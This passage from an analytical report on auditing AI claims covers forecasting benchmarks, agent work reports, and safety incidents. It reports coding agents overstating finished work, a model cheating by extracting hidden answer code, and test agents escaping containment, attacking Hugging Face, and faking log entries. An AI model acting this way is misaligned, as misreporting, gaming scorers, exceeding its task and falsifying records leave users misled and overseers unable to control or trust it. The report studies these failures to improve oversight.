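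Someone would still have to decide what is true, and a government or company that controlled the adjudicators could use them for censorship or propaganda. Evans and colleagues proposed limiting this danger by penalizing only egregious falsehoods and letting AI systems state any view with suitable caution. A system could say that the Earth seems flat to it, as long as it added that almost every scientist disagrees. On disputed questions, such as how minimum wages affect unemployment, adjudicators could penalize overconfidence on either side. They would also hear evidence in favour of a statement, publish much of their reasoning and keep many verdicts open to revision.

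These rules would limit the damage from a wrong verdict, but adjudicators would still decide which questions are settled and how much caution is enough, and those decisions would probably attract political pressure. Adjudicators would also have to understand each topic at least as well as the system they were judging. Evans and colleagues expected this to become impossible if AI kept improving. Auditors can avoid much of this difficulty with forecasts and reports of finished work, because they can usually settle them by checking later events or logs.

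### Asking about the future

Testing a language model's forecasts on past events is risky because the model may have access to the outcomes. They may be in its training data, or a search tool may return an article updated after the event.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by using only questions whose answers nobody knew when forecasters submitted their predictions. Some questions are about data series such as share prices, and others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One of those sites, Metaculus (2026), also runs live tournaments for AI systems, or bots. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus hid its human professionals' forecasts so that the bots could not copy them.

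Because the organizers choose the questions, developers can't pick easy ones. They could still answer only a few and hope to get lucky, so Metaculus ranks bots by total points instead of the average. The main drawback of live questions is the delay. A new system waits 50 days before it appears on ForecastBench's main leaderboard.

### How close AI systems are to expert forecasters

Human professionals kept a narrow lead in the spring tournament. Metaculus combined the forecasts of ten professionals into one team and those of leading bots into another, then compared the teams on 99 questions. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy, the bots scored −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Individually, nine of the ten professionals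 earned more points than any bot.

ForecastBench compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41).

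A test that finds no difference doesn't prove that two forecasters are equally good, and this comparison was indirect. The superforecasters had made their forecasts in 2024, so the Forecasting Research Institute had to extrapolate from those results, which it warned becomes less reliable over time. It planned to ask them for new forecasts in autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the age of the human forecasts is a real weakness.

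On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the summer Metaculus Cup, the first time one had won a seasonal cup, and other AI systems finished second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that humans had taken the top two places in the spring cup and an AI had finished third. Forecasters on Metaculus had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer cup, though a single win can't show that they were wrong.

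A forecasting cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot, and the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such results to those of exhibition matches rather than rigorous head-to-head contests. The best bots and the best humans are probably about equally accurate on questions that resolve within a few months.

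### How much of the skill is borrowed

On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters usually see the market's recent price, which is already a good probability estimate. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) compared 527 entries with the prices available to them and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the price. After Dominus corrected for the number of tests, no entry was significantly more accurate than the price, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close to being so.

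ForecastBench converts Brier scores, after adjusting them for the difficulty of the questions, into an index:

100 × (1 − √Brier score).

A forecaster who always says 50% scores 50, and one with perfect foresight scores 100. By Dominus's calculation, copying the market price would score about 71 on market questions. ForecastBench's own test models scored 68 when they were given the price and 51.5 when they weren't, so almost all of their advantage over always saying 50% came from the price. A reader who saw only the 68 would credit that advantage to the models' own skill. The superforecasters, who also saw the price, scored 4.7 points more than copying it would, and Cassi's system scored 5.7 points more than copying would.

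Dominus recommends publishing the copier's score next to the others. Doing the same would improve any test that gives a system a strong starting answer, such as a medical test that comes with the relevant guideline.

### Short records and long forecasts

In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* noted that most of ForecastBench's resolved questions had short time horizons. The Metaculus Cup is also short, covering about four months. Researchers use short horizons because, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes, they don't want to wait fifty years for the result of an experiment.

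A short record can hide an error that becomes serious over a longer period. Suppose that an event has a 1% chance of happening each month, but a model treats the chance as 2%. The true probability that the event happens within four months is 3.9%, and the model's forecast is 7.8%. On 50 such questions, about two events should occur instead of the four the model predicts, a difference that luck could easily explain. The mistake adds only 0.0015 to the model's expected Brier score. Within ten years, however, the true probability is 70% and the forecast is 91%, so the same mistake adds 0.044, about thirty times as much.

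Even this example assumes that the monthly risk never changes. A forecaster can do well over a few months by looking up how often something has happened and assuming that little will change, and language models can look this up very quickly. But new laws and technologies change the rates over decades.

Astral Codex Ten reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, despite good records on other subjects. Some experts count these errors as one large miss, because advances in AI are correlated, and expect forecasters to do better in future. Others suspect that historical base rates are a poor guide to AI progress. Both explanations give an auditor a reason to check a forecaster's record separately for each subject.

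For now, people can mostly compare long-range forecasts only with one another. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI systems how likely it was that the rate of respiratory infections such as colds would halve in the United States by 2040. They answered 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't test the forecasts against the outcome, and all three may have relied on the same evidence.

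Games partly avoid the wait for outcomes. Astral Codex Ten describes how the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game Civilization, to study forecasts of an action's effects. Researchers can replay a game from the same saved position, change one thing and see how often each outcome follows. Nobody yet knows how well skill at forecasting a game carries over to forecasting the real world.

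### Reports of finished work

AI agents that write software usually end a job with a report of what they did, and many users read the report instead of the code. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 coding sessions, describes a developer who asked an agent to confirm that a feature was complete and working. The agent replied that all ten tasks were in place. When the developer tried the feature, it failed because the database lacked a column.

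In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) measured how often coding agents make unfaithful claims about their work. They sampled real coding sessions at random, took one report from each and kept 435 that described actual work. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the earlier conversation and the record of the agent's commands and their results, and another verified the judgements. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it went beyond what the record established. They did not count a claim as unfaithful merely because nobody had run a test, and they set aside claims they could not settle from the record.

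Of the reports examined, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Allowing for sampling error alone, the rate for such sessions is probably between 33% and 42%. A report can contain many claims, and an unsupported claim may turn out to be true, so the share of jobs that failed may not be 37%.

Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after users challenged them. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, often after doing real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the result to the wrong copy of the project. Information available to the agent would have exposed the mistake, so such a claim comes close to what Evans and colleagues call a negligent falsehood.

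*Multi-step SWE* (2026) compares agents' reports with the results of hidden tests instead of with logs. Agents reported completion without naming any shortcomings in 52% of the steps they had failed and 73% of those they had passed. Such a report is therefore only 1.4 times as likely after a success as after a failure. If half of all steps succeed, it raises the probability of success from 50% to 58%. However, two Claude models mentioned shortcomings in 68% and 52% of their failed steps, while no other model did so in more than 37%.

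Admissions of failure seem more trustworthy than claims of completion. In one set of tasks in *AgentSWE* (2026), all nine reports that the record did not support were claims of completion, and the record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. This fits Robert Townsend's reasoning about lenders, which implies that auditors should concentrate on claims that benefit the claimant. In another set of tasks, *AgentSWE* compares agents' statements with logs of their changes and finds at least one contradiction in 13 of 33 runs.

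An agent's own tests are weak evidence that its work is correct. *FeatureArc* (2026) gave agents a series of features to build and checked the results with hidden tests. The work passed the hidden tests 52.9% of the time when the agents' own final tests passed, and 47.9% of the time when those tests failed. An agent that misreads a requirement will probably write a test with the same misreading.

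Other results are more encouraging. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes small coding jobs that offered agents a shortcut that looked like finished work. Most of the 14 agent configurations never reported a job as done after taking the shortcut. But each had only 12 chances, and 12 clean runs rule out only rates above about 22%, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. The experiment also counted a narrower kind of failure than Yang and colleagues did, because an agent can overstate its results without taking a shortcut.

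### Who holds the logs

When researchers run a benchmark, they keep their own record of what the agent did. In ordinary use, the record may be on the customer's computer or the vendor's servers, and an outside auditor has to ask for it. If the vendor supplies only a summary, the auditor can only compare the agent's report with the vendor's summary.

A complete log can still mislead. *AgentSWE* warns that an entry marked as completed doesn't show that the files ended up in the intended state. The auditor therefore also needs the finished files, so that someone can run them. The software that carries out the agent's commands should write the log, and the agent should not be able to edit it.

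Reading logs by hand is slow, so Yang and colleagues built an automated detector on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The detector caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. When they only asked the same model whether a report contained unfaithful claims, those figures fell to 60% and 79%. The detector did better because it was told which kinds of discrepancy to look for. Both versions could read the log, which makes them more useful than a language model that judges a report by its wording.

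### When the score depends on the scorer

The detector was sometimes stricter than Yang and colleagues. One agent reported that a software installation had created a file. The researchers accepted the claim because the file had not existed before, the installation had succeeded, and such installations normally create it. The detector flagged the claim because nobody had confirmed that the file was there. Both standards are defensible, but the stricter one would produce a higher rate of unfaithful claims for the same agents.

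Systems can also learn to exploit the way they are scored. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what a computer would display in response to an agent's actions. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate.

The effect of a scoring choice can be enormous. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit organization that tests AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It tried to measure the model's *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. But the model often cheated, meaning that it exploited bugs in the tests or used methods the task did not allow. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in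 three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tests can measure reliably |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for a customer who wants the job done within the rules. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so the resulting estimate of 11.3 hours may understate its ability. Counting the cheating attempts as successes credits the model with ability it didn't demonstrate, and discarding them removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It published all of them, which let readers see how much the estimate depended on how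 cheating was scored.

The evaluation also depended on OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning and information about internal incidents, but could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. METR says that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but cautions the public against relying on the evaluation as formal oversight.

The tests used to score a model's work are sometimes wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems that developers have widely used to compare models, and automated tests decide whether each solution works. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the problems and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had selected problems that models often failed, so the rate for the whole set is probably lower, but the roughly 82 problems with flawed tests already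 make up 16% of the set.

OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Flawed tests lower a model's score and remembered answers raise it, so nobody can tell from the score alone which error is larger. A rising score could mean that newer models are better programmers or that they have seen more of the answers.

### Checking answers against each other

If the outcome won't be known in time, an auditor can still look for contradictions in a model's answers. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, for tasks where people can't tell whether an answer is right. They found a chess engine that gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions, and an AI judge that granted a defendant bail only after they added a felony to his criminal record. They also found that GPT-4 sometimes forecast that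 a sporting record would get worse over time, which is impossible.

Suppose a model gives a 40% probability that someone will break the marathon world record by the end of 2030, and a 30% probability that someone will do so by the end of 2035. Anyone who breaks it by 2030 also breaks it by 2035, so the second probability can't be lower than the first. Replacing both forecasts with 35% would improve the total of the two Brier scores whatever happens:

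| When someone first breaks the record | Total for 40% and 30% | Total for 35% and 35% |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2030 | 0.850 | 0.845 |
| From 2031 to 2035 | 0.650 | 0.545 |
| Not by the end of 2035 | 0.250 | 0.245 |

The auditor can therefore show today that the model's forecasts could have been better, without knowing how fast anyone will run. The table shows only that 35% is a better forecast than the contradictory pair, so 35% could still be a poor forecast.

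In 2024 Paleka, Tramèr and other researchers applied such checks to language models that make forecasts. They measured inconsistency as the amount a trader could earn by exploiting it. In the marathon example, a trader could buy a bet that pays $1 on 2035 from the model for 30 cents and sell the model the same bet on 2030 for 40 cents, for a profit of at least 10 cents whatever happens. The more consistent forecasters also tended to have better Brier scores, so the check is useful as an early indicator of accuracy.

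That correlation may weaken once developers start optimizing for consistency, because a system's answers can be consistent but uninformative or wrong. If it answers 50% to every yes-or-no question, its forecasts for 2030 and 2035 are consistent, and so are its forecasts that an event will and won't happen. A model that gives 1% for 2030 and 2% for 2035 is also consistent, even if someone breaks the record next month. And a model that has learned a wrong date for a treaty may give the same wrong date however the auditor words the question.

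## Safety claims compared with later incidents

Regulators and developers often have to accept a safety claim before there are any outcomes to compare it with. If an accident or a breach follows, investigators can trace it back to the claim and find out where the check of that claim went wrong. The result is a *case report*, a detailed account of one failure. Case reports can show how a check failed but not how often checks fail, because hardly anyone investigates approvals that turned out well. Investigators also know the outcome, so early warnings look clearer to them than they did to the people who received them.

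### Volkswagen

From 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that it advertised as clean. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certified each model based on laboratory tests in which a car follows a fixed driving programme on rollers. The limit for nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog, was 0.07 grams per mile.

In 2014 Thompson, Carder and colleagues at West Virginia University published measurements of three diesel cars' emissions on the road, in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organization, commissioned the study, expecting American diesels to be a good example for Europe. The engineers drove the cars with portable measuring equipment through Californian cities, on motorways and in the hills. Both Volkswagens in the study passed the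 team's laboratory tests. On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides, depending on the route, and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed at or below the limit.

Although three cars would be far too few to test most claims, they were enough to raise serious doubts here because all cars of a model run the same software and the gap was far too large to be a measurement error. But the road results did not prove that Volkswagen had cheated, because driving uphill or accelerating hard produces more pollution than the laboratory programme, and many other diesels in Europe also exceeded their limits on the road.

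Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year and recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update. California's regulator then retested the updated cars using a version of the official laboratory test with one part repeated. Emissions rose as the test went on. In September 2015, with regulators refusing to approve its next models, Volkswagen admitted that its software detected when cars were being tested.

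According to the EPA's notice of violation, the software detected emissions tests from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. A car being tested on rollers turns its wheels at speed but hardly needs steering. If the readings matched a test, the software ran the emission controls fully, and otherwise it turned them down. Contag and colleagues (2017) later examined the code and found that it compared the distance a car had covered over time with the known profiles of official tests.

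The software was in about 11 million cars worldwide, and Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017. This is the clearest case of an outcome check exposing a false certified claim, because the limit was a number, outsiders took the measurements, and the BMW showed that a diesel could meet the limit on the same roads. But the cars had been polluting for about six years before the claim was exposed. Barrett and colleagues (2015) estimated that the excess emissions would cause about 59 early deaths in the United States, a figure that depends on models of how pollution spreads and affects health.

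The European Commission had been preparing a road test since 2011, and the scandal made the test harder for car makers to resist. Since September 2017 new models in the European Union have had to pass a test on public roads with portable equipment, and since September 2019 the rule has covered all new cars. At first a car could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, and regulators later reduced this to about 1.4 times. Software can't easily recognize a test that looks like ordinary driving, but the rules still set ranges for temperature, altitude and driving style, so a car could emit more outside them. Since 2020 national authorities have also had to check vehicles already on the market, with at least one test for every 40,000 new registrations.

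### Accident investigation and near misses

In aviation, the people who investigate accidents are separate from those who approved the aircraft, because investigators may find fault with the approval. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board determines the probable cause of a crash and recommends changes. It cannot order those changes, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, has to reply within 90 days. The FAA can then require every operator of the aircraft to make a repair.

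Manufacturers and airlines supply experts to the investigation because they know the aircraft best. The board still runs the investigation, takes charge of the flight recorders and writes the report. It can investigate without the manufacturer's invitation, and the manufacturer has no right to delete passages from the board's findings.

Investigations can also overturn an assumption behind certification. In 1996 a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800 off New York, killing all 230 people on board. Designers had accepted that tanks might contain flammable vapour, as long as nothing could ignite it. Investigators could not establish for certain what had ignited the vapour, but concluded that relying only on keeping out ignition sources was not safe enough. In 2008 the FAA required many airliners to have systems that make the vapour less flammable.

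People can learn the same lesson from a near miss as from a fatal accident, if someone reports it. In December 1974 a TWA flight hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction, and 92 people died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident. United warned its own pilots, but nobody passed the warning on to TWA.

The FAA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. NASA runs it, so pilots do not have to report their mistakes to the agency that can punish them. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA cautions that people choose what to report, so the number of reports about a problem does not measure how common it is.

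### What the 737 MAX inquiries found

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading set off MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight, which crashed into the Java Sea. On 10 March 2019, a faulty reading set off MCAS repeatedly on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which also crashed. The two crashes killed 346 people.

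Boeing had assumed during certification that pilots would recognize an unwanted MCAS activation and respond within about four seconds. In its 2020 report on the aircraft, the US House transportation committee described a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing had this result six years before the first crash but did not tell the FAA about it.

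The FAA has never had enough engineers to examine every part of an airliner, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. The committee found that several of these employees at Boeing knew of the simulator result but did not pass it on. In a 2016 survey, 39% of the employees who responded said they had perceived potential undue pressure. A panel of experts from NASA and ten aviation authorities reported in 2019 that Boeing had spread information about MCAS across many documents. The FAA did not know enough about the system to judge which approvals it could safely delegate. Boeing had also made MCAS much more powerful during development without fully updating the safety assessments it had given the FAA.

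In December 2018, after the first crash, the FAA's own analysis estimated that the MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime, or roughly one every two or three years, if nobody fixed the software. The agency had already ordered airlines to remind pilots how to respond, and it let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on a repair. The second crash came three months later. One crash does not refute the estimate, but an expected 15 fatal accidents was a strong reason not to wait for another crash.

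Delegation has an advantage because Boeing's engineers understand the aircraft better than government inspectors can, and commercial flying became extremely safe under this system. The inquiries criticized the conditions under which Boeing's employees did the checks. Like the pollution auditors in Gujarat before the reform, these employees depended on the company whose work they were checking. In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over which employees receive this authority, prohibited companies from interfering with them, and required manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information.

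### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

AI developers test whether their models can do dangerous things, such as breaking into computers. They often switch off safeguards for these tests to measure the model's full ability. Safety then depends on the claims that the model can't reach the outside world and that it will stay within its assigned task.

In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI described a test environment that it had meant to keep separate from both its internal systems and the public internet. In July its AI agents got out of that environment during a test of hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The report gives this sequence:

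| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Security staff trace an alert to agents in a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff discover that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests after making repairs |
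| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI links that activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

A single exception refutes a claim that agents cannot reach the internet, so checking it doesn't require waiting for more outcomes or calculating a score, as checking a claimed failure rate would. OpenAI had such an exception by late May, 55 days before it linked its agents to the breach. The exception came from a training run rather than the hacking test, but the runs shared some internal services. The missing step was the last of the six, a consequence that follows automatically when a check fails.

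OpenAI responded in July by repairing the weaknesses it had found, but the agents then escaped through one it had missed. Littlewood and Strigini advised against trusting a repair to safety-critical software until the software had run for a long time without a failure, but OpenAI restarted its tests within two days. It has since conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. According to its report, the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood the significance of the agents' messages.

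Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was unaware of the attack while it was happening. Even the alert of 19 July concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI. If the agents had stopped after 13 July, OpenAI might have needed Hugging Face's help to discover that its own agents were responsible.

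### The investigation by METR and Redwood

OpenAI investigated the incident itself, with help from the security company CrowdStrike. It also invited METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and methods.

They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

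About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, which OpenAI had not intended. The agents looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. Their instructions allowed only one method of solving each task, and their written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack was outside their task.

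In July, the technology news site The Decoder had reported, based on OpenAI's first statements, that the agents were trying to steal the test answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. The agents could already produce the correct answers within hours, but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not installed such a check. An outsider who had seen only the attack would probably have missed this motive, so the access was useful. However, the evidence for the motive is largely the agents' written reasoning, which does not always reveal what influences a model.

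The agents also tried to falsify the record. About 7% of the records contained a faked result, where the log showed a different command from the one the agent had run. All the fakes that the investigators found were small experiments, but they could not rule out having missed better ones. To test whether the records were complete, they traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the message board.

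The first set of records Wijk and colleagues examined would have been less reliable. OpenAI had selected about 285 records by searching for signs of the intrusion, a search that could miss agents that used the message board but took no obvious part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noted this limitation, and OpenAI invited them back to examine a broader set of nearly 1,200. They say the additional visits substantially changed their understanding.

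Even in six days, three investigators working every day would each have had to read about 72 records a day, many of them longer than a shelf of books. They delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's actions were plainly malicious and deceptive. The investigators found no sign that it lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

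OpenAI also limited what Wijk and colleagues could examine. The agreement covered seven questions about events from 26 June to 13 July. It excluded the earlier messages in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and whether its planned repairs would work. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, apart from the general terms of the engagement. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted in the text.

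The investigators were unusually open about their worry that a harsh report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. They say this influenced some of their judgement calls, although they stand by their conclusions. Air accident investigators have much less reason to worry about this, because airlines cannot refuse an investigation. The conditions at OpenAI make the findings about the agents' behaviour more credible than a purely internal account, but leave OpenAI's safety claims largely unexamined.

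### Breaches that took longer to emerge

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organizations during tests of hacking ability. The tests had been incorrectly configured and did not separate practice targets from real ones. According to a July report by Anadolu Agency, the tests dated back to April, and code from one of the models had run on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed the earliest breach at least three months after it happened, and the public account relied mainly on the company's own examination.

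In another case, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal for Medicare, a public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of the access in August and reported it on 10 September, 12 weeks after it happened. When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, it did not yet know about the Medicare access, so even a completely candid statement would have left it out.

The delays matter because an organization that doesn't know about a breach can't change its passwords, warn its customers or look for further damage. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, so it had already replaced some of the stolen credentials when OpenAI contacted it. An organization with weaker monitoring would have depended on the developer to tell it about the breach.

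### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The state's central allegation resembles an outcome check. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contrasts OpenAI's alleged assurances of strict control and constant oversight with what its agents did. The complaint alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, and that the company ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped.

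OpenAI's own technical report lists the warnings, which supports part of this. The two sides seem to differ on how the company found out. The state's lawyers write that OpenAI claims to have learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. In the technical report, OpenAI credits its own alert of 19 July, followed by an exchange with Hugging Face the next day. Either way, OpenAI found out days after the attack had ended.

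The state also alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the number comes from what the company told the attorney general's office and does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

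OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. As quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he described an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, including published technical and independent reports and stronger safeguards. In his complaint, Bonta alleges that the full extent of the violations is unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations".

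The state wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of up to $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total at most $400,000, a trivial amount for a company of OpenAI's size. But a court could count violations differently. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, based on the number of deceptive communications about its medical implants. Court-ordered changes to its practices may matter more to OpenAI than any penalties.

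Lawsuits like this could also make developers less willing to disclose incidents. California relies on a number OpenAI supplied and on events OpenAI described publicly. A developer that kept worse records would have given the state less to cite. Aviation addresses this problem by protecting people who promptly report honest mistakes, while still allowing punishment for crimes and deliberate violations. That protection would be harder to justify for a company that had misled the public about its safeguards, as California alleges OpenAI did. OpenAI disputes this.

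### Estimating the incidents nobody reported

In its incident disclosure framework, published on 16 September, OpenAI promised to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain", as Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* notes. METR wants developers to go further by logging incidents systematically and having independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the developer's investigation, according to The Decoder. New reporting duties and agreements with outside evaluators may give the public more information, but developers will probably still find most of the incidents.

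Outsiders can estimate how many incidents a developer has missed if they have a second list from another source. Biologists use the same method to count fish. They catch and mark some, release them, and see what share of a second catch carries the mark. If a developer lists *a* incidents, the affected organizations independently list *b*, and *c* appear on both lists, the estimated total is

*a* × *b* / *c*.

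Suppose a developer has logged 80 incidents, and outside organizations have detected 20, including 10 on the developer's list. The developer has found half of the outsiders' incidents, so it has probably found about half of all incidents, which gives an estimated total of 160. The two lists together contain only 90.

The method assumes that being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other. But an agent that causes an outage is easier for everyone to notice than one that quietly copies a file, so the lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. The lists also have to be final before the developer and the affected organizations contact each other. The July attack would qualify for the second list because Hugging Face detected it itself, but a breach that an organization learned of from the developer would not.

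To calculate a failure rate, an auditor would need a complete count of incidents and the total number of runs. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments alone. The auditor would also need a fixed definition of losing control, and would have to separate runs with the usual safeguards from runs without them, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran under conditions that OpenAI's customers never encounter.

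## What laws, standards and audit agreements require

Most of the rules that now cover AI developers require them to write down safety procedures, follow them and report serious incidents. Hardly any require someone to compare a developer's claims with outcomes as a matter of routine. SR 26-2 describes that comparison for banks, but it is unenforceable and leaves out generative AI. The other main American and European instruments looked like this in December 2026:

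| Instrument and status | Claim examined | Outcome data required | Who sees it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (duties start December 2027 or August 2028) | The system meets the Act's requirements, including on accuracy | Performance throughout the system's life; serious incidents | The provider; authorities get incident reports and can demand the rest | Correction or recall; fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
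| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models (enforceable since August 2026) | The developer has assessed and reduced large-scale risks | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | Restriction or recall; fines on the same scale |
| California SB 53 (in force) | The developer follows its published framework and tells the truth about catastrophic risk | Critical safety incidents | The state's emergency office | Up to $1 million per violation |
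| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (enacted) | None yet; they set up rules for auditors | None | Public register of auditors | Unregistered auditors may not work |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | The developer complies with safety rules | Left to the audit | The auditor; the public sees published results | Published findings |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer follows its published safety protocol | Safety incidents | A state oversight office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
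| White House Accord (voluntary) | Safety controls work as intended | None specified | A committee of the company's board | None in law |
| New York City Local Law 144 (in force) | Hiring software's selection rates by sex and race | Past selections | The public | Fines for a missing audit, none for a bad result |

### The EU AI Act

The Act's rules for high-risk systems come closest to requiring an outcome check. A company that sells a system for ranking job applicants, for example, must declare its accuracy in the instructions for use. The company must also collect data on the system's performance for as long as customers use it, and check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. If it doesn't, the company must correct it or take it off the market.

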